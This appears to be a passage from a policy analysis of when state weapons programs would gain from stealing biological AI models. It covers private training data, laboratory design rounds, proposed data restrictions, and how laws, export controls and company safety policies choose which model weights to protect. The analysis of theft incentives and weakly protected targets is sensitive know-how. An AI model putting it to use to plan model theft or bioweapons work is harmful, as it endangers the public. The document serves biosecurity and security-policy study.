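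Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) expresses more concern about what states could gain. The forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, expects sophisticated actors to be interested in agents that can coordinate complicated biological work and leave fewer signs for others to detect. Such agents could be valuable even to a program with plenty of scientists, because a project that needs fewer people has fewer who might reveal it. The forum based its view on conversations with experts and describes the risks as preliminary.

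Coding agents now let people without specialist training adapt existing biological models to narrow tasks at low cost, which also makes a small model cheaper to rebuild.

A state might steal a frontier language model for its intelligence services, armed forces or companies, so its weapons program may never have to decide whether the model is worth stealing. In a ranking for *AI Security Priorities*, experts from industry, government and civil society gave first place to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets, a concern that extends well beyond biology. Some of the agenda's authors work for companies that sell AI security, but they did not do the ranking. Once the state had the weights, its weapons program could use them for little more than the cost of running a free model, so even a small advantage would be worth having. Few other parts of a government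 would want a specialized protein model, so the weapons program would probably have to justify the whole cost of stealing one.

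## When would a stolen biological model be hard to replace?

A weapons program could justify stealing a specialized biological model if rebuilding it took much more than chips and a competent team. The most likely obstacle to rebuilding is a lack of training data. The teams that matched AlphaFold 3 could all train on the same public protein structures. If a developer's data is private, a rebuilder must first collect a substitute, so the cost of the training run understates the cost of replication.

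### EDEN and its data

In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) describe EDEN, a family of DNA models from the British company Basecamp Research. They trained the largest version, which has 28 billion weights, on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA from BaseData, the company's private collection. This DNA comes from communities of microbes in soil, water, animals and other environments. The models are intended for medical uses, such as designing enzymes that insert a healthy gene at a chosen place in the human genome.

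The training run took 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,008 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. At 30% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, the formula used for Evo 2 gives 1.8 million GPU-hours, or 11 weeks and $3.7 million. Denain and Wu's full ranges for utilization and price give $2.3 million to $11 million. The FLOP figure looks sound. The run had 640,920 steps of about 16.5 million tokens each, or 10.6 trillion tokens including overlaps and padding. At six operations per weight per token, that gives a total within 10% of the stated one.

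EDEN's chip time cost a little less than Evo 2's, and a state program could easily afford it. Collecting the data took much longer than training. Fortune's *Basecamp Research gathered genomic data from 100 million species* (2026) traces the collection to a 2019 Arctic expedition. (The headline's 100 million is about a hundred times the number of new species in the company's own papers.) Basecamp Research (2026) describes five years of sampling at more than 150 locations in 28 countries. According to Munsamy and colleagues, the sampling required 208 permits and ten agreements to share the benefits with the sample providers.

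The company's accounts of EDEN do not include the cost of this work. Employing twenty people for five years, at the $250,000 a year each assumed earlier, would cost $25 million, about seven times the cost of the chip time, not counting travel or sequencing. That figure is a guess, but the data seem unlikely to have cost less than the chip time.

Five years probably overstates how long a second collection would take. Munsamy and colleagues write that BaseData can now grow by more than two billion genes a month, and at that pace its first ten billion would take five months. But the company collecting them already has partners in place. A state program could ignore the permits and royalties, but it would have trouble sampling in 28 countries without attracting attention, and might have to collect only within its own borders.

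### How much the private data added

Basecamp Research's BaseData is only somewhat larger than public collections by raw count. It has 9.7 trillion letters, compared with 8.8 trillion in the public collection behind Evo 2, and ten billion genes, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of seven billion public protein sequences. The company claims that BaseData is more than ten times larger than all public resources combined. That figure seems to come from its 2025 preprint, *Breaking Through Biology's Data Wall*, where it refers to the diversity of known proteins after allowing for near-copies. This narrower claim is more plausible because public data are very repetitive. According to the preprint, five species account for 68% of the sequence data in one large public archive.

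Munsamy and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether the extra diversity makes a better model. They trained a pair of models at each of three sizes (100 million, one billion and seven billion weights). One model in each pair learned from 350 billion letters of BaseData, and the other from 350 billion letters of public DNA, also from microbial communities. They then measured each model's perplexity, which would be 4 for a model that guessed at random among the four DNA letters.

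At 100 million weights, the model trained on public data did better. At seven billion, the one trained on private data did. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of results:

private data: perplexity ∝ FLOP^(−0.058)

public data: perplexity ∝ FLOP^(−0.047)

With ten times as much computation, perplexity falls by about 12.5% for models trained on the private data and 10.3% for those trained on the public data. This small difference compounds as computation increases. The two curves should cross between the smallest pair of models, at about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the largest, at about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. If the curves continued unchanged to the scale of the full EDEN, perplexity would be 5% to 9% lower with the private data than with the public data. A team with public data would need three to eight times as much computation to match that, which would cost $11 million to $31 million in chip time.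 A state could afford this, so on these figures it could make up for lacking the private data by buying more computation.

The extrapolation is unreliable because each curve is based on only three model sizes. No one trained a counterpart to the 28-billion-weight EDEN on the public data, and there may not be enough of that data to do so. The public collection has about 854 billion letters from microbial communities, so a run of EDEN's length would have to go through them more than 11 times, and Cheng's work on protein models found that repetition brings diminishing returns or memorization. The test also left out the other 91% of Evo 2's training data. The paper describes the test set only as held out from both datasets, so it is not entirely clear whether the two models in each pair were tested on the same sequences.

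Many of the researchers work for Basecamp Research and may own shares in it. Nvidia has also invested in the company, and some of the co-authors are Nvidia employees. A 2026 Basecamp conference poster, *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, repeats the two exponents, but it is not an independent check.

Munsamy and colleagues' explanation of the result makes the data look easier to replace. They think the larger models benefit from seeing neighboring genes together, and BaseData's stretches of unbroken DNA average about 18,000 letters, compared with 4,000 in the public set. If they are right, anyone rebuilding the data needs longer stretches more than a million new species, and might get those stretches by sequencing samples from their own territory more thoroughly.

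The free alternative, Evo 2, is also good. When Munsamy and colleagues gave EDEN and Evo 2 the start of a well-known bacterial gene, both reliably completed it. EDEN was better than Evo 2 and the other DNA and RNA models at predicting how mutations affect microbial proteins. Scientists can also use some of EDEN's own design models through Claude Science, an Anthropic product, as Basecamp Research announced in June 2026.

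EDEN's most impressive results came from further training on a narrower set of private data. To design the gene-inserting enzymes, the team searched BaseData for natural examples paired with the DNA sites they target, then used those to find more in public databases. The resulting model produced working enzymes for all 14 sites tested in the human genome. The paper reports the overall share of designs that worked as 53.6% in one place and 63.2% in another.

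Each of the three versions of this enzyme model improved on the last, but model size and training data grew together, so it is impossible to tell from these versions how much of the gain came from the data. The smallest had one billion weights and 3,300 target sites, the next had seven billion and 340,000, and the largest had 28 billion and four million. Still, the paired examples are probably harder to replace than the general model, because someone rebuilding the enzyme model could not download millions of them. A thief who copied only the general model's weights would not have them either.

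EDEN illustrates cost and not danger, since its developers removed potentially hazardous sequences before training.

### Private laboratory measurements

DNA sequences are among the easiest biological data to get. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) concluded that good training data are scarce and fragmented in most of the life sciences, with sequences and molecular structures as the notable exceptions. Most other data come from experiments, each of which costs money.

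Protein structure data is cheap to obtain only because scientists share it. AlphaFold was trained on measured structures of about 200,000 proteins from a public database. If a company had kept those measurements private, anyone rebuilding the model would have to repeat them. At $10,000 per protein, a figure assumed purely for illustration, this would cost about $2 billion, not including computing.

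The committee found that missing data limit biological models most on complicated tasks. Existing tools could design simple molecules, but the committee judged that knowledge and data were too scarce to train models that could design a new virus or bacterium, or modify existing ones in a general way. Part of this may be out of date, since Munsamy and colleagues cite models that had designed whole genomes. Physical production was a second obstacle, which better data would not remove.

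If nobody has the data to train a model, there is no model to steal. The first developer to collect that data would own a model that is hard to replace as soon as it is trained. The committee calls data a leading indicator of new abilities and recommends an "if-then" strategy, in which US agencies watch for important new datasets and then test for the abilities these might produce. Watching for these datasets could also show early that a model will need better protection.

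When a model is trained on private measurements, a thief would usually gain more by stealing the measurements than the weights. With the measurements, the thief could train a model for a few million dollars at most, retrain it whenever a better design appeared, and check its predictions against real results. With only the weights, the thief would have to find out independently where the predictions fail.

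File size also affects whether a thief would take a model's weights or its training data. One of the specialized datasets that Munsamy and colleagues used to adapt EDEN for designing antibiotics has 64 million tokens, or about 64 megabytes at one byte each. EDEN's weights fill about 56 gigabytes, nearly 900 times as much. The main training collection, however, has 9.7 trillion letters, which take up about 2.4 terabytes even when packed tightly, more than 40 times as much as the weights. A thief might therefore settle for the weights of a model trained on an enormous sequence collection, but would have little reason to when the valuable data take up far less space than the weights.

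### Rounds of design and testing

Some developers put a model through many rounds of the design cycle that Hie describes. In their first experiment on gene-inserting enzymes, Munsamy and colleagues chose 176 of 818 candidates, made each one and measured its activity. They expect their designs to need further rounds of improvement before any becomes a medicine.

Each round depends on the results of the one before, so a rebuilder cannot run them in parallel. If a round takes three months and a developer has completed eight, catching up takes about two years, and extra money would shorten that only a little. This delay raises T, the value of the time saved, more than it raises R. Saving that time may be the strongest reason to steal a small model that was cheap to train.

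The published literature would be of little help to someone rebuilding the model. *Building stronger AI foundations for drug discovery*, in Drug Discovery News, mentions that available datasets underreport failed results. A company that has tested thousands of designs knows which ones failed, but anyone starting from public papers would have to repeat many of those failed tests.

The weights contain much of this advantage if the developer trained the model on the results of every round. A thief would then get in a day what took the developer two years. But the advantage is narrow, because a model refined over eight rounds to design one kind of enzyme for gene therapy may be no better than a free model at designing anything else. A program with a different goal would have to start its own rounds. The test records would be useful for longer, because the thief could also learn from them how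 to measure success.

A state program with its own laboratories could run the rounds itself. As with the Soviet bomb, stealing the model would save time only if design was the bottleneck.

### Restricted datasets

A stolen model can be hard to replace if its training data are not for sale. For example, a hospital group might let approved researchers train a model on patient records inside its own computer system and allow only the finished model to leave. A rival company could not buy equivalent records, but a government that runs a health service might already have them.

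The weights can be the better target here because they may be easier to reach. The training records are kept under strict controls, while the model is stored on an ordinary university server. A copy of the model would contain the general patterns it learned and perhaps a few memorized records, which is worse than having the data but may be all that a thief can get.

### Know-how

Outsiders who copied EDEN's weights would probably still lack practice in collecting samples, sequencing them consistently and labeling the results across dozens of countries. They could already copy the model's design, because Munsamy and colleagues used the same type of network as Meta's Llama 3.1 and published its dimensions and training settings. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* also reports that this standard design improved more as models grew than the two newer kinds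 of network the company compared it with.

A program that wanted this knowledge would do better to recruit people than to steal files. Few people are available to recruit, since Drug Discovery News lists a shortage of people with the right skills among the obstacles to using AI in drug development. But scientists can change jobs legally and sometimes move as a group, as the builders of ESM3 did when they joined Biohub. Recruits also stay useful as the field changes, whereas EDEN's weights will become outdated. By June 2026 Basecamp Research had sampled more than 200 locations, and its next project, the Trillion Gene Atlas, aims for about a hundred times as many genes. A weapons program would find it harder than a company to recruit openly, and each recruit might reveal the program.

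### Proposals to restrict sensitive data

Several proposals from 2026 would make some biological data harder to get. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) suggests grading data by how much they could contribute to dangerous AI abilities. The five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, would bring stricter technical controls at each step, but the great majority of biological data would stay open. The scheme concentrates on new data because no one can withdraw what is already public. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent the misuse of biological AI.

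In an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed two dangers that the scheme addresses. AI could help novices do what they otherwise couldn't, and it could raise the limit of what experts can do. A state program mainly involves the second danger.

One objection to restricting data is that it slows useful science. The problem is worst in an outbreak, when researchers need open data most urgently and the security case for restricting it is also strongest. A tiered system would need a way to grant exceptions within days.

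RAND's August 2026 strategy includes data controls as one part of a larger defense. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* groups the strategy's nine measures by purpose: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks. The strategy covers only extreme events, at least about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

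Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that the country should build "biodata factories" to produce data for curing diseases, with "tiered systems of access" for the data most open to misuse. Guerra is more concerned about open data from universities and research institutes than about drug companies' data, because companies already restrict access to theirs. These priorities make sense if the concern is misuse by anyone with an internet connection, but they are nearly reversed for theft, because the models most worth stealing are trained on data that outsiders cannot get.

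RAND's analysts do not expect such controls to stop a state. They sorted attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with AI and life-science research close to America's. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state program has to be deterred. ScholarPeer adds that several of the defenses weaken if the United States acts alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. A state that can run its own experiments could produce some of the restricted data itself, so data tiers would raise the replication cost a great deal for a weak state and much less for a strong one.

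The National Academies' committee, however, recommends that US agencies pay for more public, AI-ready datasets, while treating federal databases as strategic assets. Good public data would make closed models easier to rebuild and therefore less worth stealing.

### How restrictions change the value of theft

Restricting data raises the value of stealing any closed model already trained on it. In the earlier worked example of a biological model with a poor free substitute, rebuilding cost $6 million and took one year, and the gain from theft was $9 million.

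Suppose a government then restricts the training data, so that rebuilding the model takes $30 million and three years. The replication cost no longer limits the gain, which rises to $12 million, the model's full advantage over the free one. If the makers of free models also lose access to the data, their models fall further behind. The program might then pay $8 million a year for the closed model instead of $3 million, which would raise the gain over the same four years to $32 million.

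| Illustrative figures, in $ million | Replication cost (R) | Value of time saved (T) | Advantage over best free model (A) | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data open | 6 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Data restricted, free models as good as before | 30 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Data restricted, free models fall behind | 30 | 24 | 32 | 32 |

This is not a reason to leave dangerous data open. A program that fails to steal the model can rebuild it within a year while the data are open, so guarding the weights adds little safety. Once the data are restricted, rebuilding it takes three years of expensive work, and guarding the weights does much more to protect the public.

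But the restriction is only as strong as the protection of the models trained on the data. For $10,000, the program could steal a model from a poorly protected university laboratory and avoid spending the $30 million and three years that the restriction was supposed to require. No one can control open-weight models trained before the restriction, although they will gradually fall behind newer models.

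Restricting a dataset can make a model already trained on it several times more valuable to a thief. The model's developer may not notice, because the model itself has not changed and the decision was about someone else's database. An agency that restricts a dataset would need to find out who has already trained on it and warn them before the restriction takes effect.

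## How do laws and company policies choose which models to protect?

Most laws apply to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation or money, and AI companies' own policies depend mainly on what a model can do. Few current rules depend on how hard a model would be to replace, though export law has an older test of whether a buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. A frontier language model meets nearly all of these conditions, while a closed protein model the size of ESM3, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and $2 million to train, meets almost none.

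### Training cost

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers would have had to set up protections against theft before training such a model, including theft by "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient, well-resourced hackers who often work for states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous.

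At today's prices, a model that met the compute test would normally have met the $100 million cost test too. By the formula used earlier for Evo 2, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 94 million GPU-hours, or $187 million at $2 an hour. The cost test would have mattered only if the price had dropped below about $1.07 an hour, and developers would then have escaped the duty even though their models were no less dangerous.

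A cost test spares small companies and universities expensive compliance work. But SB 1047's test was a poor guide to which models are worth stealing, because it counted the cost of computing and left out the cost of data. EDEN's data probably cost several times as much as its chip time and would be the slow part of any rebuild. Even a complete count would have measured only the cost of replicating a model, and in the earlier worked example of a language model, doubling that cost added nothing to the thief's gain.

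New York's legislature used the same two tests in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Training on 13 million exchanges with Claude might take only about $440,000 of chip time, so many imitations would fall below that threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to align with SB 53, California's replacement for the vetoed bill. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

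The main duties of SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever the training cost. These developers must publish and follow a plan that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A large drug company could easily have the revenue, but its protein model would still fall outside the law because it is too small and too specialized.

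### Training compute

The only US compute threshold written for biological models lasted less than 15 months. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if the training data were primarily biological sequences. The reports had to cover who held the weights and how the company protected them, but the order set no standard for protection. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

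Converting the thresholds into chip time shows how far apart they are:

| Threshold | Laws and rules | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | ESM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, mainly biological sequences | 2023 order (rescinded) | $187,000 | 11 times above |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $19 million | 9 times below |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2023 order, SB 1047 (vetoed), SB 53, RAISE Act, 2025 export rule (rescinded) | $187 million | 93 times below |

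In early 2024, Epoch AI found only one model in its database, xTrimo, that exceeded the biological threshold, by a factor of six. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Halstead later counted three models above it, adding ESM3 and Galactica, a Meta language model whose training data included some biology. Epoch AI thought the order probably didn't cover Galactica, because biological data were not the majority of its training data.

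The order did even less to prevent theft than these counts suggest. xTrimo's developers were Chinese, and Meta had already released Galactica's weights, so ESM3 was the only one of the three whose weights an American company still had to guard. Evo 2, at 22 times the threshold, came out a month after the rescission, and its developers released the weights. EDEN is closed and about 20 times the threshold, but its developer is British.

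Compute thresholds suit language models because more computation usually means more ability, and only a few companies can pay for the largest runs. Halstead argues that both conditions hold less well for biological tools, because the tools do such different jobs that compute is a weaker guide to their risk, and many research groups in many countries can afford to build them. For example, Genentech's $48 model roughly matched the far more expensive ESM-3B at predicting the effects of mutations, so a compute limit set between the two would separate models that are about equally good at that task. A team can also adapt a free model with very little further training, as EvoIF's developers did.

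Lowering the 10²³ FLOP threshold would not solve the problem. RoseTTAFold's training compute was about 270 times lower, and a limit low enough to include it would also cover a great many harmless models, most of which are already freely available. One practical advantage of using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, without testing anything dangerous.

The words "primarily biological" also left out models trained on a lot of biological data but mostly on text. Epoch AI pointed out that a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. Its data could include all of the roughly seven billion public protein sequences and still be mostly text. At the average length in Cheng's dataset, those proteins would make up about 15% of the total.

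Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer of such a model must provide adequate cybersecurity for it and the hardware that holds it. The Act has no separate threshold for biology. In 2024 Halstead found it unclear whether any biological tool could count as general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 largely settled the question. Under them, a general-purpose model should be able to generate language, or to make images or video from text. Evo 2 would not qualify because it produces DNA sequences, but a language model that could also design molecules would qualify.

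These thresholds also miss some strong language models. Training DeepSeek V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European limit. Z.ai's final training runs for a year of releases cost about $27 million in total, which would buy roughly 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so none of those models can have come close to 10²⁶. This gap matters little for theft when a company gives its weights away, but a company that keeps its models closed could train them just as efficiently.

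Biological models may eventually reach the general compute thresholds. If the training compute of the largest ones grew by a factor of 3.7 each year from Evo 2's level, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around the start of 2028. But EDEN, the next very large model, used slightly less compute than Evo 2.

### Measured capability

Leading AI companies decide how much protection a model needs based on what it enables people to do, which is closer to what a defender worries about. Anthropic (2023) published an early policy of this kind, which reached version 3.3 in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides biological risk into three tiers, and its older *Preparedness Framework* sets out what happens when a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind released the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

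| Company | Threshold for biology | Protection attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | At least ASL-3, the company's own standard |
| Anthropic | Helps with novel weapons | At least ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | Helps novices create known threats (Tier 2, similar to High) | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Lets an expert develop a novel threat, or does all the work without people (Tier 3, similar to Critical) | Safeguards during development too |
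| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe harm | Roughly RAND's SL2 |

Anthropic made the clearest reference to governments in March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for novel weapons to more closely match the threat it had in mind. OpenAI's Tier 3 describes the kind of expert a state program employs, though it does not mention states.

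The security required at these thresholds is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The company designed ASL-3 security to stop most attackers, such as criminal groups, but not state hackers who target it. In May 2025 it also excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 must stop, where before it had excluded only highly skilled insiders working for a state. So a model could be good enough to help a team of weapons experts while the minimum security Anthropic guarantees would not stop their government's hackers. Anthropic may do more than the minimum, but it may still be unable to stop the most capable states, as Nevo and colleagues warned.

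Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 security, which should stop a lone professional hacker, for models that reach its biological threshold. It recommends SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. The company evidently considers the theft of an automated AI researcher more dangerous than the theft of a model that has only reached the biological threshold.

A thief can take a model before its release, so the timing of protection matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 required ASL-3 safeguards before the company could store a model that had passed the relevant threshold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for deployment at High capability, and during development only at Critical. In practice the company has acted earlier. In June 2025, as its models approached High capability in biology, OpenAI described additional security controls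 it was putting in place.

OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is a reasonable way to keep the standard from loosening as every company's models improve. But a model can stay above the threshold long after people can download something just as good, when protecting it from theft achieves very little.

A small biological model would probably never undergo any of these tests. OpenAI's governance framework covers only the models that California and the EU regulate, and the other policies concern the companies' frontier models. A protein model also cannot guide a novice, so the lower thresholds do not fit it. Testing it against the higher thresholds might require producing new dangerous knowledge and checking it in a laboratory. Halstead considers this too risky and expensive, and recommends that governments instead review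 published research on each tool. This approach works for most biological models, but a company that keeps its best model secret may publish nothing to review.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes sorting these tools into four levels by how much they could contribute to misuse. It is based on six case-study interviews, 15 further interviews and a workshop. Anyone may have the complete code, data and weights of a level 1 tool. At level 2, users must be identifiable and belong to a suitable institution or group. At level 3 they also need a reason to use the tool, and at level 4 they need a specific project. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can apply the checks for the level below, because it can monitor how people use the tool.

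Under the framework, training on new experimental data instead of public data can raise a tool's level, because such data may give it abilities that no other tool has. This makes the framework better than a compute limit at identifying models that are hard to replace. Carter and Butchello also recognize that a competent user with the code and data can train an equivalent model. They accept releasing the code and data if the computing would be prohibitively expensive, but a state could pay for any biological training run on record.

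Managed access mainly screens people who request access, and a thief would bypass that screening. A state could also request access through a real research institute. The framework is voluntary, and Carter and Butchello warn that institutions with few resources or high staff turnover may find even basic checks hard to maintain. Those institutions would probably find it even harder to secure a level 4 model against a professional intrusion.

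Under a June 2026 executive order, US agencies are to use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service. A biological model would not qualify, however capable it was. Developers may volunteer a covered model for up to 30 days of government review before other trusted partners get it.

### Availability elsewhere

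US export law has had a test of "foreign availability" since the Cold War. The Commerce Department can lift a national security control if a country subject to it can get enough of a comparable item from a non-US source to make the control ineffective. The president can keep the control anyway if lifting it would harm national security. In 1989 the department used the test to free exports of a common class of personal computer to the Soviet bloc, over the Pentagon's objections. Congress also recognized in today's main export statute, from 2018, that controls imposed by one country work less well on goods widely available abroad.

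Quantity is never a problem for an AI model, because one copy is enough. AlphaFold 3 would be a poor candidate for a control, since Baidu and ByteDance have built models of similar accuracy in China. Chai-1 and Boltz-1 are American, so they would not count as foreign sources, but anyone can download them. A closed American model trained on private data would be a better candidate, as long as no foreign developer had comparable data. If cyber skills are a fair guide, a control on the best closed language model might be justified for six or seven months, until a Chinese open-weight model caught up.

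This trigger comes closer than the others to measuring A, the advantage of a closed model over the best free one. But it requires a yes or no answer about whether two models are comparable, when a program may care about a small difference in one particular skill. It also counts only models that already exist, so a closed protein model that a good team could rebuild in six months gets the same answer as one that would take six years.

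The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of a model anyone can download. This is sensible if the downloadable model is better at everything. But the exemption does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a closed model that is worse overall could still be better at biology.

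### Export limits on models

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the government would normally have refused one, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved. Biological models were trained with far too little compute for the rule to affect them.

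The government never enforced the rule. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The withdrawal also removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Older rules still require a license to export anything under US jurisdiction, of any size, if the exporter knows it is for biological weapons.

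Between those two dates, the government restricted particular models by letter. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that the government wanted time to strengthen its own systems (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and Fortune (2026) reported that access returned worldwide.

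Mayer Brown considers the letter unprecedented because the department treated use of a model over the internet as an export, whereas it had earlier advised that remote use of software was not one. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The concern was again hacking, but the letter governed what Anthropic could offer customers and did not set a standard for guarding the weights. A similar letter could cover a small biological model just as quickly, but only if officials knew that the model existed and why it mattered.

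The November 2026 rule restricts chips instead of models. Data centers abroad now need a license to use advanced US chips to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 30% utilization, that many chips would need 14 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only about 16 weeks for one the size of Evo 2's. The rule could therefore make a frontier language model much slower to rebuild, and a stolen copy more valuable, but barely change how long it takes to rebuild a biological model.

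## How much should replication cost count in setting security priority?

One argument for ranking models by replication cost is that this cost limits how much a thief can save. If a state program can rebuild a model for $10 million, stealing it saves at most $10 million and some time, however good the model is. Stealing a model that cost billions could save far more. The few companies that build the most expensive models can also afford to protect them, whereas *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by RAND's European branch, counts 1,131 biological tools across 76 countries. Spending $1 million a year to guard each tool would cost more than $1.1 billion a year, and much of that would go to tools that are harmless or already free.

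Weights need guarding because of the harm a thief could do with them, and replication cost measures only what the thief saves by stealing them. Replication cost affects how much harm protection prevents only by delaying a program that has to rebuild the model because it can't steal it.

### Four models compared

Suppose a government wants to rank an open-weight biological model, a closed one built from public data, a closed one built from private laboratory measurements, and a frontier language model. It considers only the risk of a biological catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Suppose also that a state program with any one of the biological models raises the chance of that catastrophe by one in 100,000 for each year it has the model, which is $10 million of expected harm per year. For the language model, the increase is one in 25,000, or $40 million per year.

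A theft adds harm only during the thief's lead, the time until the program could have rebuilt or downloaded an equivalent model. The lead is one year for the model built from public data and three years for the one built from private data, because the program would have to repeat the experiments. It is half a year for the language model, because free models catch up. Without extra protection, each closed model has a 30% chance of being stolen in the coming year. Protection lowers this to 10% for the biological models and 20% for the language model, which attracts the most capable attackers. All these numbers are assumptions.

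| Illustrative figures, in $ million | Harm per year of lead | Lead in years | Extra harm from a theft | Cut in theft risk | Harm prevented | Yearly cost of protection | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight biological model | 10 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Closed biological model, public data | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 points | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed biological model, private data | 10 | 3 | 30 | 20 points | 6 | 1 | 6 |
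| Frontier language model | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 points | 2 | 50 | 0.04 |

Ranking by replication cost would put the language model first, even though, on these figures, protecting the private-data model prevents three times as much harm for a fiftieth of the cost. Ranking by training cost would be worse, because it would put Evo 2, which anyone can download, above the closed version of ESM3.

If rebuilding the public-data model cost $20 million instead of $10 million but still took a year, nothing in its row would change. For the language model, the rebuild time doesn't matter either, because a free model would be available before the rebuild finished. So a high replication cost should raise a model's priority mainly when it comes from slow work that money can't speed up, such as rounds of experiments. Cost also matters more if the likely thief is a state that couldn't afford the rebuild.

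The length of a model's lead can change its priority. Other teams matched AlphaFold 3 in about four months. If they matched the public-data model as quickly, protecting it would prevent less than $700,000 of harm a year, less than the protection costs. The private-data model's lead could also be closer to one year than three if more computation on public data turned out to be a good substitute for the private measurements. The two closed biological models would then have about the same priority.

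Harm per year is the least certain input. If the language model's annual harm were $60 million instead of $40 million, it would cause as much extra harm as the private-data model, and no one can estimate such small probabilities precisely enough to tell these figures apart. The ranking per dollar is more stable, because the language model would have to be 150 times as dangerous as assumed to match the private-data model.

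That comparison understates the case for securing the language model, though. Its developer would buy most of the protection anyway to keep its product from competitors, and governments also want to keep the model's hacking abilities from rival states. The biological risk therefore has to justify only the security that the developer would not otherwise buy.

### Danger and training cost

One objection to ranking models by cost is that cheap ones can be as dangerous as expensive ones. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built biological tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks, and that the large models struggle with cases very different from their training data. A weapons program with one narrow problem might therefore prefer a small model.

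A defender of ranking by cost could accept this and still argue that guarding one copy of a cheap model achieves little, even if the model is dangerous, because it is also cheap to rebuild. That argument holds when the rebuilder knows what to build and can get the data, but not when a model that trained in a few hours first needed years of laboratory work. It also assumes that everyone who might end up with the model could rebuild it.

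### If a stolen copy spreads

A small terrorist group could not build a model that a state could rebuild for $10 million in a year. But the group could get the model if the state stole it and the copy then leaked, or if the state passed it on. A leak is as permanent as an open-weight release, even though the developer did not choose to release the model.

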